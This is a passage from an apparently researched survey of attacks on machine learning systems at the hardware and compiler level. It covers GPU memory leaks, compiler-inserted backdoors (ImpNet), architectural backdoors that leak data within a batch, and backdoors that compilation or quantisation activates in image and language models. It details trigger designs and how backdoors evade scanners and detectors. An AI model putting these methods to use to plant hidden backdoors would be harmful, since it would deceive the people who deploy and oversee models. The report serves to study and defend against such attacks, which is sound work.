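Some flaws let an attacker read data but not change it. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes one that affected GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. On these GPUs, a kernel keeps intermediate results in a small, fast area called local memory. (Nvidia calls the equivalent area shared memory and uses "local memory" for something else.) The affected GPUs did not clear this area between kernels, so the next program to run could read what the previous one had left there.

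Trail of Bits, a security company, built a program that read another user's conversation with a language model, even when the two users' programs ran in separate containers. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the flaw leaked about 5.5 MB each time a kernel ran and about 181 MB for each query to the language model, SC Media reported. The recovered text sometimes contained errors, such as "Facebook" where the model had produced a similar name like "Google" or "Amazon", according to TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*.

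The flaw threatens privacy but does little to help an attacker alter a model. The attacker sees only leftover copies of intermediate results, while the weights stay in the GPU's main memory. Putting false values into the fast memory would affect the victim only if the victim's next kernel read that memory before writing to it, which would be a separate bug. Leaked data could still help prepare another attack, since many bit-flip attacks require knowing the weights.

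GPU makers released updates. For GPUs without an update, programmers have to change every kernel that uses local memory so that it clears that memory before finishing. They also have to check that the compiler has not removed the clearing step, which it may treat as unnecessary because the kernel never uses the cleared values.

### What the ways of sharing a GPU isolate

Nvidia offers three main ways for programs to share one GPU. Time-slicing makes the programs take turns. The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets their kernels run at the same time. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the GPU in hardware into partitions of fixed sizes, each with its own memory and processing units.

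| Method | Separation of memory | Effect of faults | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate page tables, but no fixed share of memory | No guarantee that a serious fault affects only one program | Programs wait for each other and compete for memory |
| MPS | Separate address spaces on recent GPUs | An out-of-bounds access in one program can crash the others | Programs depend on each other's reliability |
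| MIG | Separate page tables and a fixed section of memory | Faults stay within one partition | Changing the partitions requires a GPU reset, and capacity may go unused |

MIG offers the strongest separation, but that separation may be incomplete. Guo and colleagues cite a 2023 study that challenged it by analysing the caches GPUs use to translate addresses. They suggest that such side channels could reveal the random addresses of a program's code.

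None of these methods prevents the attacks on neural networks described above. In those attacks the victim's own kernel overwrites the weights, so separating the victim from other programs on the GPU does not help. Separation does help against a co-tenant who tries to reach another program's memory directly, but it relies on correct page tables, which later Rowhammer attacks have corrupted.

### Containers and model servers

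An attacker can also bypass the GPU's protections by taking over the software around it. Cloud providers often run each customer's program in a container, which packages the program with the files it needs. Containers on the same machine usually share one operating system, so a program that escapes its container may gain control of the whole machine, and with it the privileged access described earlier. Confidential computing is designed to protect a model even from someone who controls the machine.

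In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a GPU. A malicious container could use the flaw to gain full control of the host. Wiz warned that on a shared machine, the attacker could steal or manipulate other customers' data and models. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

In August 2025 Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's server program for running models and answering requests over a network. A remote attacker without a password could combine them to take over the server. Nvidia released fixes in version 25.07. Wiz listed stolen models, exposed data and manipulated answers among the possible consequences. In both cases, Wiz inferred the danger to models from the control an attacker would gain, and did not measure how an altered model behaved. The inference is sound, because whoever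 controls the server can change the answers without changing the model's weights.

Nvidia has since had to patch Triton again. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026), published on 19 August, warned of vulnerabilities in versions before 26.05 and urged users to update. It did not describe what an attacker could do with the vulnerabilities. Operators can fix flaws like these with a software update, which is much easier than replacing GPUs whose memory is vulnerable to Rowhammer.

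### Checking every memory access

The most direct defence against buffer overflows is to check that each access stays within its buffer. Nvidia's debugging tool CUDA-MEMCHECK could do this for existing programs, but Lee and colleagues found that it made a set of standard benchmarks take 72.3 times as long on average. Two tools that placed canaries around buffers were much faster, at 1.5 and 3.1 times the normal running time. But canaries detect only writes that run over them, so they miss reads and any writes that jump past them.

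Lee and colleagues proposed GPUShield, which adds checking circuits to the GPU. The driver gives each buffer a random number and stores it, encrypted, in unused bits of the buffer's address. When a kernel uses the address, the hardware uses the number to look up where the buffer starts and ends. It then checks the lowest and highest addresses that a group of threads requests, instead of checking every thread. In simulations, GPUShield slowed the same benchmarks by only 0.8%.

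Lee and colleagues argued that GPUShield would stop the Mind Control attack at its first step. It would probably not stop the attack by Guo and colleagues, which overflowed one variable into another to reach the return address. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let-Me-In* that GPUShield misses such overflows because it treats a thread's local memory as one block.

Let-Me-In closes this gap without a table of buffers. It makes the size S of every buffer a power of two and starts the buffer at a multiple of S. The hardware can then calculate the start of the buffer from any address a inside it:

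start = S × ⌊a / S⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For example, a 256-byte buffer that starts at address 768 ends at 1,023. For address 1,000, the formula gives 256 × 3 = 768, the correct start. Adding 30 gives 1,030, which is outside the buffer. The formula alone would assign this address to a different buffer starting at 1,024, so the hardware has to check each calculation that changes an address, not just the final access. Let-Me-In stores the size in unused address bits and needs no extra memory lookups. Its slowdown in simulation was 0.2%, but rounding up the sizes wastes some memory.

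Other designs cover more kinds of error or work on existing GPUs. cuCatch (2023) has the compiler insert the checks and also catches many attempts to use a buffer after the program has released it. GPUArmor, by Nvidia researchers, builds on cuCatch and adds a small hardware cache for the limits of recently used buffers. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool for ordinary Nvidia GPUs, and its speed tests include two language models, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B.

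| Mechanism | New hardware needed | Average slowdown | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUShield | Yes | 0.8% | Misses overflows within a thread's local memory |
| cuCatch | No | 19%, or 36% in a later comparison | Uses 12.5% more memory |
| Let-Me-In | Yes | 0.2% | Gives limited protection for released buffers |
| GPUArmor | Yes | 8% | Leaves local memory to software checks |
| CuSafe | No | 13% | Slows the program more than most hardware designs |

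The figures come from different sets of programs, so small differences between them are not meaningful. Ibn Ziad and colleagues attributed most of GPUArmor's slowdown to interference between the inserted checks and the compiler's other optimisations, and estimated that an ideal compiler would reduce the slowdown to 2.3%. They found GPUShield could not handle five of their 28 test kernels because these used more than 128 buffers at once.

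The hardware designs have been tested only in simulation, and as of August 2026 Lu and colleagues still described existing solutions as either unavailable on ordinary GPUs or too slow. *Better Bug Detection* describes a software version of bounds checking that NVIDIA released as a compiler option in CUDA 13.1. The option stores the start and end of a buffer together with its address. It catches overflows into neighbouring buffers that the older tool missed, and in some cases it reduces the overhead of checking by nearly a factor of ten. It is part of a debugging tool that helps developers find overflows before release, and it protects a model in service only if the operator runs the slower, checked version.

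## 2022 to 2024: a compromised compiler adds a backdoor the model never had

An attacker who controls the compiler can alter a model before it runs, without needing a memory error or a weak memory cell. The idea is much older than machine learning compilers. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described a compiler that adds a backdoor to another program, even though neither the compiler's source code nor the program's shows any sign of it.

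### Thompson's compiler

A compiler is itself a program, so someone has to compile it. Programmers wrote the C compiler in C and used each version to compile the next. Thompson gave a harmless example of how such a compiler can contain information missing from its source. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, a character with the numeric code 11. To add support for \v, a programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler can translate \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v. From then on the number exists only in the compiled program, and every later version inherits it.

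Thompson hid an attack in the same way:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that the compiler recognised the Unix login program and compiled it wrongly. The resulting program accepted the correct password, but also another one that he knew.
2. He added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler and deleted both changes from the source.

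The source code of the login program and the compiler would then look normal, yet compiling either one would produce an infected program. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code. He added that such changes become harder to detect at lower levels of a computer.

### How ImpNet changes the compiled program

Clifford and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in ImpNet, an attack they posted in 2022 and published at a conference in 2024. They assume the attacker controls the whole compiler, or at least the part that produces code for one kind of chip. To use the backdoor, the attacker must also get an input containing the trigger to the finished program.

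The researchers chose to infect TVM because it is complex and widely used. TVM can leave the computation graph for a runtime to interpret, or compile the whole model ahead of time into one library of machine code. They used ahead-of-time compilation, which makes it much harder for a defender to reconstruct the graph and notice an addition.

The working version of ImpNet acts on the graph just before TVM translates it into a lower-level representation. It adds a detector, which computes d = 1 if the input x contains the trigger and d = 0 otherwise, and a malicious output t that the attacker has chosen. If M(x) is the original model's output, the infected program returns

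y = (1 − d) × M(x) + d × t

Without the trigger, the program multiplies M(x) by 1 and adds 0, which leaves it unchanged to the last digit. When the trigger is present, the result is t instead. The multiplications replace an "if" instruction, so the graph needs only ordinary arithmetic.

Clifford and colleagues also designed a version for TVM's lower-level representation. It runs two threads that write to the same output, timed so that the malicious one finishes last when the trigger is present. It did not work because TVM's ahead-of-time compiler did not support the necessary parallel loops. They considered this an implementation problem rather than a fundamental one. However, an attacker who adds support for a new chip to an existing compiler has to work at this lower level, so the experiments did not fully demonstrate that kind of attack.

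### Hiding the trigger in text and images

A compiler can add any code it likes, so its trigger can be an exact pattern that would be difficult for a neural network to learn. ImpNet looks for a pattern of repetition. The attacker chooses a sequence of ones and zeros, s1 to sM. An input x1 to xN contains the trigger if there is some value A and some starting point Δ for which, at every position i from 1 to M,

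x(i+Δ) = A if s(i) = 1

x(i+Δ) ≠ A if s(i) = 0

In a 2024 poster, Clifford and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence 1001001 and the phrase "and it works and is versatile and". Here A is the word "and", which appears in exactly the positions marked 1. Another repeated word would work equally well, so the attacker can write many triggers for the same infected model.

In one demonstration, a program that detects harmful text flagged a threat to blow up buses and train stations, but passed it after the researchers added a comma. The program treats a comma as a separate item, so adding one moved the later words into the required positions. The researchers also hid triggers in other passages by inserting blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces. The software that splits text into items did not recognise words containing these characters and replaced each word with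 the same "unknown" marker, which served as A. This method works on any text, but a defender can search for the unusual characters.

For pictures, the trigger is a 10-by-10-pixel square. In each of the three colour channels, the attacker sets every pixel to the area's average value or to a slightly different one, according to the sequence. Clifford and colleagues placed such a square on a cat's foot, where the picture had little contrast. The infected model's answer changed from "tabby" to "lion", although the two pictures look the same to a person.

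The picture trigger consists of 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 yes-or-no choices, so there are about 2 × 10^90 possible patterns, too many for any defender to try. An ordinary photograph is extremely unlikely to contain the right one by chance. The text trigger is weaker. Clifford and colleagues put its entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess, at 22 bits, or about 4.2 million possibilities. It did not occur in Wikipedia, so ordinary test texts are unlikely to contain it. But a defender who knew the style of the trigger could test every possibility in about 12 hours, at 10 milliseconds each. An attacker could prevent this by using a longer sequence.

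### Results

For both pictures and text, ImpNet succeeded on 100% of inputs with the trigger and caused no loss of accuracy on other inputs. These perfect scores are unsurprising, because the detector follows an exact rule rather than learning the trigger from examples. Clifford and colleagues report one set of figures for each type of input and don't break them down by model. The only infected model they name is BERT, a language model, whose compiled code they examined.

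The researchers examined the infected BERT with Ghidra, a tool from the US National Security Agency for analysing compiled programs, to see how visible the backdoor was. The program's overall structure was unchanged, but one function of 12,000 lines had gained about 600 lines and called three new functions whose names hinted at their purpose. Someone distributing a precompiled model could rename these to match the program's 114 functions that already had meaningless names. The researchers judged it impractical to find the backdoor from the compiled model alone, but they did not test whether an experienced analyst could.

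### Where attackers insert backdoors and where defenders look

Clifford and colleagues mapped 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor, lettered A to X, and 24 points where a defender could look for one, numbered 1 to 24. ImpNet enters at I, during compilation. The table shows where other backdoors for image classifiers enter and how well they work. Its figures come from different networks, datasets and triggers, so small differences mean little.

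| Backdoor | Where the attacker inserts it | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Original data (A) | 92.7% | 2.4% |
| Reordered training data | Sampling of the data (F) | 45.1% | −0.7% (a slight gain) |
| Architectural backdoor | Model design (G) | 89.1%, for any wrong answer | 1.5% |
| Handcrafted weights | Trained weights (P) | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| ImpNet | Compiler (I) | 100% | 0.0% |
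| Subnet Replacement | Operating system, while the model runs (W) | 96.1% | 0.3% |

A defender can find a backdoor only at a point that the attacker has affected. For ImpNet, this rules out most of the usual places:

| What the defender inspects | Points on the map | What there is to find |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | 1–7 | Nothing |
| Architecture | 8–9 | Nothing |
| Training settings and weights | 14–17 | Nothing |
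| Source code of the compiler | 10 | The malicious code, unless the attacker changed only the compiled compiler |
| Lower-level representations | 12–13 | Extra operations, each of them ordinary |
| Finished machine code | 21 | A few extra functions in a very large program |
| Inputs and outputs only | 24 | Nothing, unless an input contains the trigger |

Even a perfect examination of the saved model would miss ImpNet, because the saved model has no backdoor. Retraining the model would not help either, since the compiler would add the backdoor again the next time it ran.

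Black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, does examine the program infected with ImpNet. But on inputs without the trigger, that program gives exactly the same scores as a clean one from the same compiler, so it would pass the side-by-side comparisons that Chen and colleagues made with random test images.

### Defences and their limits

Clifford and colleagues explain why several defences that do not examine the data or the weights also fail. One method of testing compilers alters a model in ways that should not affect its answers and checks that the answers stay the same. This test misses ImpNet because the answers stay the same whether or not the backdoor is present. A cryptographic signature confirms who released a model but not that their compiler was uncompromised. Processing each input before the model receives it may destroy a trigger, but an attacker who knows the method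 can design a trigger that appears only after the processing. Complex processing that the operator keeps secret might work.

For pictures, Clifford and colleagues suggest running the model twice, once on the original and once with slight random noise added. The noise would destroy the exact pattern of pixels that triggers the backdoor, so completely different answers would suggest that one is present. This doubles the computation. The operator also has to keep the two runs separate, because a malicious compiler that optimised them together could put the backdoor into the combined program. They mention in their poster that the operator could instead run the model once and add noise to every input, which takes less computation but reduces accuracy somewhat. An attacker could respond to either defence with a trigger that tolerates errors, although a less exact trigger might be easier to discover.

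Another possible defense is to compile each layer separately, so that the compiler never has access to both the input and the final output. An attacker could get around this by making each infected layer copy the trigger into an unimportant part of its output, where the next layer would detect it. If different layers used different compilers, the attacker would have to infect all of them to control the answer. But this would also expose the user to the flaws of every compiler, and an infected first layer could still ruin the result.

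Reading the compiler's source code is the most direct check. Automated tools are little help because they look for mistakes such as buffer overflows, and ImpNet's code contains none. Someone would have to read the code line by line, which few people do with software this complex. Even this would miss the backdoor if the attacker had infected only the compiled version of the compiler, as Thompson did.

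Clifford and colleagues concluded that no available defence reliably stops ImpNet. They urged users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers they cannot verify. They also asked compiler maintainers to review contributions closely, even if that means supporting fewer chips. As a long-term solution, they proposed a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, like the one that already exists for C, and accepted that it might make models slower.

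### Backdoors in the architecture or the exported graph

An attacker who supplies the model can put a similar hidden path into its design. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a backdoor can survive retraining from scratch, because retraining replaces the weights but keeps the operations, including the malicious ones. The attacker could publish the code for an architecture and wait for other developers to train it on their own data. The first version of this backdoor responded to a checkerboard pattern in small image classifiers. The attacker could use it to spoil the prediction but not to choose a new one.

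Unlike ImpNet, an architectural backdoor is already in the graph before compilation, so a careful reader can find it there, though people often miss it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), cites a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added part.

Architectural backdoors can also affect other users of the same model. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently, but each user's answer should depend only on that user's input. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) broke this separation in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* by adding a few operations to models in ONNX, a common format for exchanging computation graphs. When the attacker's prompt contains the trigger, these operations copy data from one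 user's place in the batch to another's. The attacker can receive another user's answer or replace it with their own. Both attacks work every time the trigger is active, because they only copy memory.

In a subtler version, the backdoor shifts intermediate values so that the model repeats another user's prompt, refuses a request or gives a threatening answer. Küchler and colleagues tested this on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The results depended heavily on which layers they changed. In Gemma-2B-IT, forced refusals succeeded between 9% and 100% of the time, but with the best layers they succeeded 100% of the time in all three models. An attacker can try every layer in advance and keep the best. Targeting a particular person is harder, because the attacker does not control whose requests are in the same batch.

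Küchler and colleagues also built a tool that can prove a graph keeps users separate. It gives each user a number and attaches two labels to every value in the graph, the lowest and highest numbers of the users who might have influenced it. A value from user 3 starts with the labels (3, 3). When an operation combines two values, the tool combines their labels:

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

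Combining values from users 3 and 5 gives (3, 5). The two numbers differ, so more than one user may have influenced the result. The model's weights belong to no user and start with (+∞, −∞), which leaves any other pair unchanged when the two are combined. If every output carries only its own user's number, the graph is safe. The tool doesn't need a full list of users for each value, and it checked even the most complex models in less than 30 minutes.

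The researchers ran the tool on 1,680 ONNX files from the sharing site Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe, found that 269 leak information between users, and did neither for the remaining 1,050. The tool cannot handle graphs in which the size of the data depends on its content, and it does not support every ONNX operation. Each proof also covers only one set of input sizes, so an attacker could design a backdoor that works only at another size.

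The 269 leaks were unintentional. They came from an operation that converts numbers to 8-bit integers and sets the step size from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If a batch contains only one user's values, ranging from −1 to 1, the operation rounds them to steps of about 0.008. If another user's data in the same batch contains the value 10, the steps grow to about 0.043 and the first user's values change slightly. Küchler and colleagues think this leak may be difficult to exploit.

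Their proof assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully. A compiler infected with something like ImpNet could add a leak to a graph that had passed the check.

### Has anyone found a compiler backdoor in use?

Attackers have infected ordinary programming tools. In *Ken Thompson*, a blog post about the 1984 lecture, jpluimers (2016) gives the example of a virus that affected the programming system Delphi in 2009.

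Childress and colleagues write that the security company Protect AI found the first confirmed cases involving machine learning models. They say someone added hidden branches to models while exporting them to ONNX or TensorFlow's file format, and that the models then appeared on public sites. But elsewhere in the survey they call the same findings suspicious rather than confirmed, because nobody had publicly shown that a trigger could activate the branches.

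The sources they cite do not support the stronger claim. Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* explains, in general terms, a warning from the company's scanner. It names no infected model, attacker or compiler, and gives no evidence that anyone added a branch during export. Palo Alto Networks' later version of the page, also titled *Understanding Model Threats*, names none either.

Protect AI's scanner found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues of every kind, including files that can run harmful code when a user loads them, according to *4M Models Scanned* (2025). The survey also links this total to architectural backdoors, for which *4M Models Scanned* gives no number. The report lists "additional architectural backdoors" among the scanner's achievements, but describes only an extension of the detection from ONNX to other formats.

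A warning from the scanner is weak evidence of a backdoor on its own. In the online discussion *security warning on model.onnx*, hugging-joe asked the developers at Minish Lab about a backdoor warning for one of their models. They believed it was a false alarm, probably caused by the model's unusual design, and pointed to their public conversion code. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* shows the same warning for a model from Nvidia's own account, which a July 2026 scan rated "Suspicious".

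These sources therefore contain no confirmed case of a machine learning compiler adding a backdoor outside research. The scanner could not detect a backdoor like ImpNet, because it examines the ONNX file, and the compiler adds the backdoor only when the user compiles that file.

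## 2025: an official compiler activates a backdoor hidden in the weights

ImpNet works only if the attacker controls the compiler. In September 2025, Chen and colleagues described an attack called DcL-BD that works with an official, unmodified compiler. The attacker publishes a model in which the trigger has no effect. After the victim compiles the model, the trigger makes it give the answer the attacker chose. The compiler's ordinary optimisations change the last digits of some intermediate results, and the attacker has prepared the weights so that those digits determine the answer. The compiler has no bug and adds no malicious operations.

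The attacker supplies the model and has no further contact with the victim's system until they send it an input containing the trigger. In the main version of the attack, they know which compiler the victim will use. They can usually run the same compiler themselves, because many are publicly available.

Earlier attacks used quantisation in a similar way. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) cites Qu-ANTI-zation, a 2021 attack in which a model behaves normally until the user quantises it, storing its weights in fewer bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a replication that succeeded more than 90% of the time with 8-bit weights. Such attacks are possible because many weights round to the same value, as *AGENTQ* (2026) explains. With a step size of 0.01, for example, 0.046 and 0.054 both become 0.05. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization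 Attacks* (2026) describes how an attacker trains a harmful language model, then removes the harmful behaviour from the full-precision version only. The attacker can do this by adjusting each weight within the range that still rounds to the same value as in the harmful model. Egashira and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on language models in 2024, and *AGENTQ* extends it to agents that use tools. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies only a small add-on to a trusted model and does not know how the victim will quantise it.

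### How compilation changes the last digits

Compilers often keep the model's number format, so the attacker has much smaller changes to exploit than in quantisation. These changes come from combining operations, as in the toy network mentioned earlier, where TVM fuses ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 into 0.1x + 0.2.

FP32 can only approximate 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the compiler calculates the new constant as 0.3 − 0.1 in FP32, it gets about 0.20000002, which is one step above the closest available number to 0.2. For x = 2, the two programs then compute:

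- *Original:* 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40000001
- *Fused:* 0.2 + 0.20000002 = 0.40000004

No other FP32 number lies between these two results. For x = 1, both programs give the same result, so the difference depends on the input as well as the compiler.

Compilers can also change the rounding by splitting a long sum between processor cores, which then combine their partial totals. Large neural networks add up millions of products, so the rounding can change in many places.

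DcL-BD uses such differences to break decision equivalence, which requires a model to make the same prediction before and after compilation for every possible input. The model still appears to meet this standard in ordinary tests.

### How a rounding difference can decide the answer

Just above 1, the next number in FP32 is 1 + 2^(−23), or about 1.00000012. Suppose that, when the trigger is present, some value inside the network is 1 in the original program and 1.00000012 in the compiled one. Suppose also that this value stays below 1 in both programs when the trigger is absent. The attacker subtracts 1 from it by changing a constant term in the layer. ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero, then gives:

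- *Original program, with the trigger:* max(0, 1 − 1) = 0
- *Compiled program, with the trigger:* max(0, 1.00000012 − 1) = 0.00000012
- *Either program, without the trigger:* 0

Before the subtraction, the two triggered values differed by about one part in eight million. Afterwards, one is zero and the other is not. Later layers can multiply the nonzero value as much as the attacker likes, while the other stays at zero. Four layers that each multiply by 100 would turn 0.00000012 into about 12, which is large enough to change a prediction.

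In a real network, the attacker cannot count on finding such a convenient value. DcL-BD creates one in three steps:

1. The attacker splits the network at its first activation layer, which is a layer such as ReLU. They then design a trigger that makes the first part produce larger values than any ordinary training picture does. This separates inputs with the trigger from inputs without it.
2. The attacker compiles the first part and compares its values with those of the original, with and without the trigger. For each channel, they look for a threshold that the compiled program usually exceeds when the trigger is present and that the values in the other three cases usually stay below. They subtract this threshold by changing the layer's constant term.
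3. The attacker retrains the rest of the network to give the correct answer in those three cases, and the chosen answer when the compiled program receives the trigger.

Chen and colleagues first look for a threshold that separates the cases at least 95% of the time, and relax this requirement if they can't find one. The retraining then teaches the later layers to respond to whatever difference remains.

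Training in the third step needs gradients, but compiled programs usually lack the functions that calculate them. Chen and colleagues therefore used the original second part of the network in place of the compiled one during training. This works because the two behave almost identically when they receive the same values, and the important difference has already arisen in the first part.

Convolution probably helps the attack work on many different pictures. The first layer computes each value from a patch of neighboring pixels. When that patch lies entirely inside the trigger, the layer performs the same calculation regardless of the rest of the picture, so the rounding can also be the same each time.

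Chen and colleagues tested the attack with each step removed in turn. Removing either the specially designed trigger or the threshold left an ordinary backdoor that worked about 66% of the time both before and after compilation, so a test of the saved model could reveal it. Without the retraining, the attack failed, and the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 87.65% to about 38%.

### Results before and after compilation

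The main tests used six image classifiers with 0.65 million to 21.4 million weights. The researchers compiled each one with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, for both an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU, which makes 36 combinations. The trigger was a square, 8 pixels wide, in the top-left corner of the image.

| Dataset | Networks | Random guessing | Attack success before compilation | Attack success after compilation |
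|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | ConvNet, VGG16 | 10% | 9.7–10.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | ResNet-18, VGG19 | 1% | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 categories | ResNet-34, ResNeXt-29 | 0.5% | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% |

Chen and colleagues summarise these results as 100% success, but only 20 of the 36 combinations reached exactly 100%. The lowest figure, 96.64% for ResNeXt-29, would still be enough for most attackers.

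On ordinary pictures, the compiled models were between 0.3 and 3 percentage points less accurate than clean versions of the same networks. A victim would probably not notice, because they have only the attacker's version. Comparing the original model with the compiled program would not help much either, because the two disagreed on at most nine in 10,000 ordinary test pictures, and clean models disagreed with their compiled versions on up to six.

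The researchers then ran four backdoor detectors on the uncompiled models. Neural Cleanse, for example, tries to reconstruct a trigger by searching for changes to a picture that lead to a particular answer, while STRIP disturbs the input and examines how the answers change. The DcL-BD models scored similarly to or better than clean models on all four detectors. Models with BELT, a conventional backdoor included for comparison, scored clearly worse.

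This result is strong evidence that scanning a downloaded model is not enough. Chen and colleagues did not run the detectors on the compiled programs, so the result doesn't show whether a detector could find the backdoor after compilation. Detectors that need gradients, such as Neural Cleanse, would be hard to use on a compiled program for the same reason that the attackers could not train one directly.

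### When the victim uses a different compiler

An attacker who guesses the wrong compiler may still succeed. Chen and colleagues prepared models for one combination of compiler and hardware and then compiled them for the others. The backdoor in a VGG19 model prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU had a 100% success rate in every setting, while those in many other models worked in only some settings. Attacks generally transferred better to CPUs than to GPUs.

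The attacker can also limit the backdoor to one setting by choosing a threshold that separates the target compiler from all the others. A ConvNet prepared this way had a 99.79% success rate with torch.compile on a GPU, and about 10.8%, close to random guessing, in the other five settings. Someone investigating a wrong answer could send the same picture to the same model on another machine and see nothing unusual.

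The attack also reached 100% with two other compilers, TensorRT and IREE, which is based on the compiler framework MLIR. It remained effective when the researchers changed the trigger's size or moved it to another corner. It worked better in FP16 and FP32 than in the more precise 64-bit format, as expected for an attack that relies on rounding. All of these additional tests used the ConvNet, the smallest of the six networks, so they are weak evidence about larger ones.

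### Do these attacks work on language models?

Chen and colleagues also attacked BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they used to classify computer code and Yelp reviews. The triggers were harmless-looking passages, such as a statement that a review reflects only the writer's personal opinion. Before compilation, the attack succeeded about 1% of the time on code and 18 to 19% on reviews, similar to the rates for clean models. After compilation, it succeeded 99% of the time in all four tests. Unlike chatbots, none of these models generated text.

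*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack on seven generative language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. This backdoor also needs a trigger in the input and an optimised version of the program, but it uses a layer near the end of the network instead of the first activation layer. The attacker measures which values in that layer differ most between the ordinary and optimised programs, changes some of the layer's weights to enlarge the difference, and retrains the layers that follow. In the smallest Llama model, the attacker changed only 2.44% of the weights in the chosen part of the layer.

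Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of optimisation: TorchInductor, the code generator in torch.compile; CUDA Graphs, which records a sequence of GPU kernels so that the program can restart them with less delay; and quantisation to 8-bit integers. The table gives averages for inputs with the trigger, over all seven models and four tasks.

| Optimisation | Correct answers without the optimisation | Attack success with the optimisation |
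|---|---|---|
| TorchInductor | 89.1% | 85.1% |
| CUDA Graphs | About 59% | 61.7% |
| 8-bit quantisation | About 96% | 95.4% |

The results for CUDA Graphs are weak. Each task had only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would give the attacker's answer about half the time. The trigger also caused many wrong answers without the optimisation, which would make the backdoor easier to notice. Recording and replaying kernels does not itself alter the arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to other changes that accompany it. Quantisation alters the numbers most and gave the most reliable attack.

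When the researchers moved the models prepared for TorchInductor to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, the average success rate fell from 85.1% to 55.3%. One of the Qwen models kept its backdoor on three of the four tasks, while one of the Llama models largely lost it. An attacker who doesn't know what software the victim uses could not rely on this method.

These experiments used generative models but did not really test what the models would write. In one task, where the model had to decide whether a medical treatment was safe, Wang and colleagues compared its scores for "yes" and "no" instead of letting it answer freely. They used 80 test examples for each task and ran each experiment once.

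The paper gives one example in which a model writes a longer answer, to a request for help with hacking a government database. The ordinary program first refuses but then offers a hacking strategy, while the optimised program begins by agreeing, so the two answers differ mainly in their opening words. The evidence that optimisation can switch a language model between two fixed answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can switch off a model's safety training.

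### Natural triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for inputs that produce different predictions before and after compilation in models that nobody had deliberately altered. They downloaded 100 popular models from HuggingFace and compiled them with torch.compile on a GPU. They found such inputs, which they call natural triggers, in 31 of the models.

Their search relied on near ties. If a model gives the category "tabby" a score of 8.000001 and "lynx" a score of 8, a tiny rounding difference can reverse the order. Ordinary photographs rarely produce such close scores, so the researchers created pictures that did. They started with 100 photographs from ImageNet and gradually changed the pixels to minimise

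(highest score − second-highest score)²

They then checked whether the original and compiled models gave different predictions for the resulting picture. If so, they replaced the least important pixels with random values, a few at a time, for as long as at least 80% of the randomly filled pictures still changed the prediction. The remaining pixels were the trigger.

These triggers are large. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 of the picture's pixels. If the picture measured 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such models, the trigger was the other 24,803, almost half the picture. By comparison, the trigger in the main DcL-BD tests covers only 64 pixels, about 6% of a small CIFAR picture.

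Chen and colleagues have some reason to call this a backdoor, because the same fixed pixels change the prediction in a very large number of pictures, and someone who tested only the original model would not see the change. An attacker who did not supply the model might also use a natural trigger.

However, these triggers lack most of what makes a backdoor dangerous. Nobody put them there to produce a particular answer. An attacker cannot add one to an ordinary photograph without replacing about half of it, and Chen and colleagues tested the triggers surrounded by random pixels rather than in recognisable pictures. The prediction changes because two categories were almost tied, so it may not be clear that either answer is correct. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can often get one without a compiler, by changing a picture slightly.

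*Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Chimera examples" for inputs that produce conflicting predictions when the same model runs with different mathematical libraries, such as those from Intel, Nvidia and Apple. This is a better name for natural triggers, which are much closer to such inputs than to a planted backdoor.

The finding still matters because it shows that compilation can change the decisions of widely used models that no one has tampered with. More than 31 models may be affected. The researchers started from only 100 photographs and used one compiler, so they could easily have missed near ties in the other 69 models.

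The problem also affects programs that try to prove mathematically that no small change to a picture can alter a neural network's answer, because they often assume exact arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that an attacker can use rounding errors to find pictures that violate such a guarantee, and can also cause wrong results by altering the network's design or weights.

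### Backdoors that depend on the GPU
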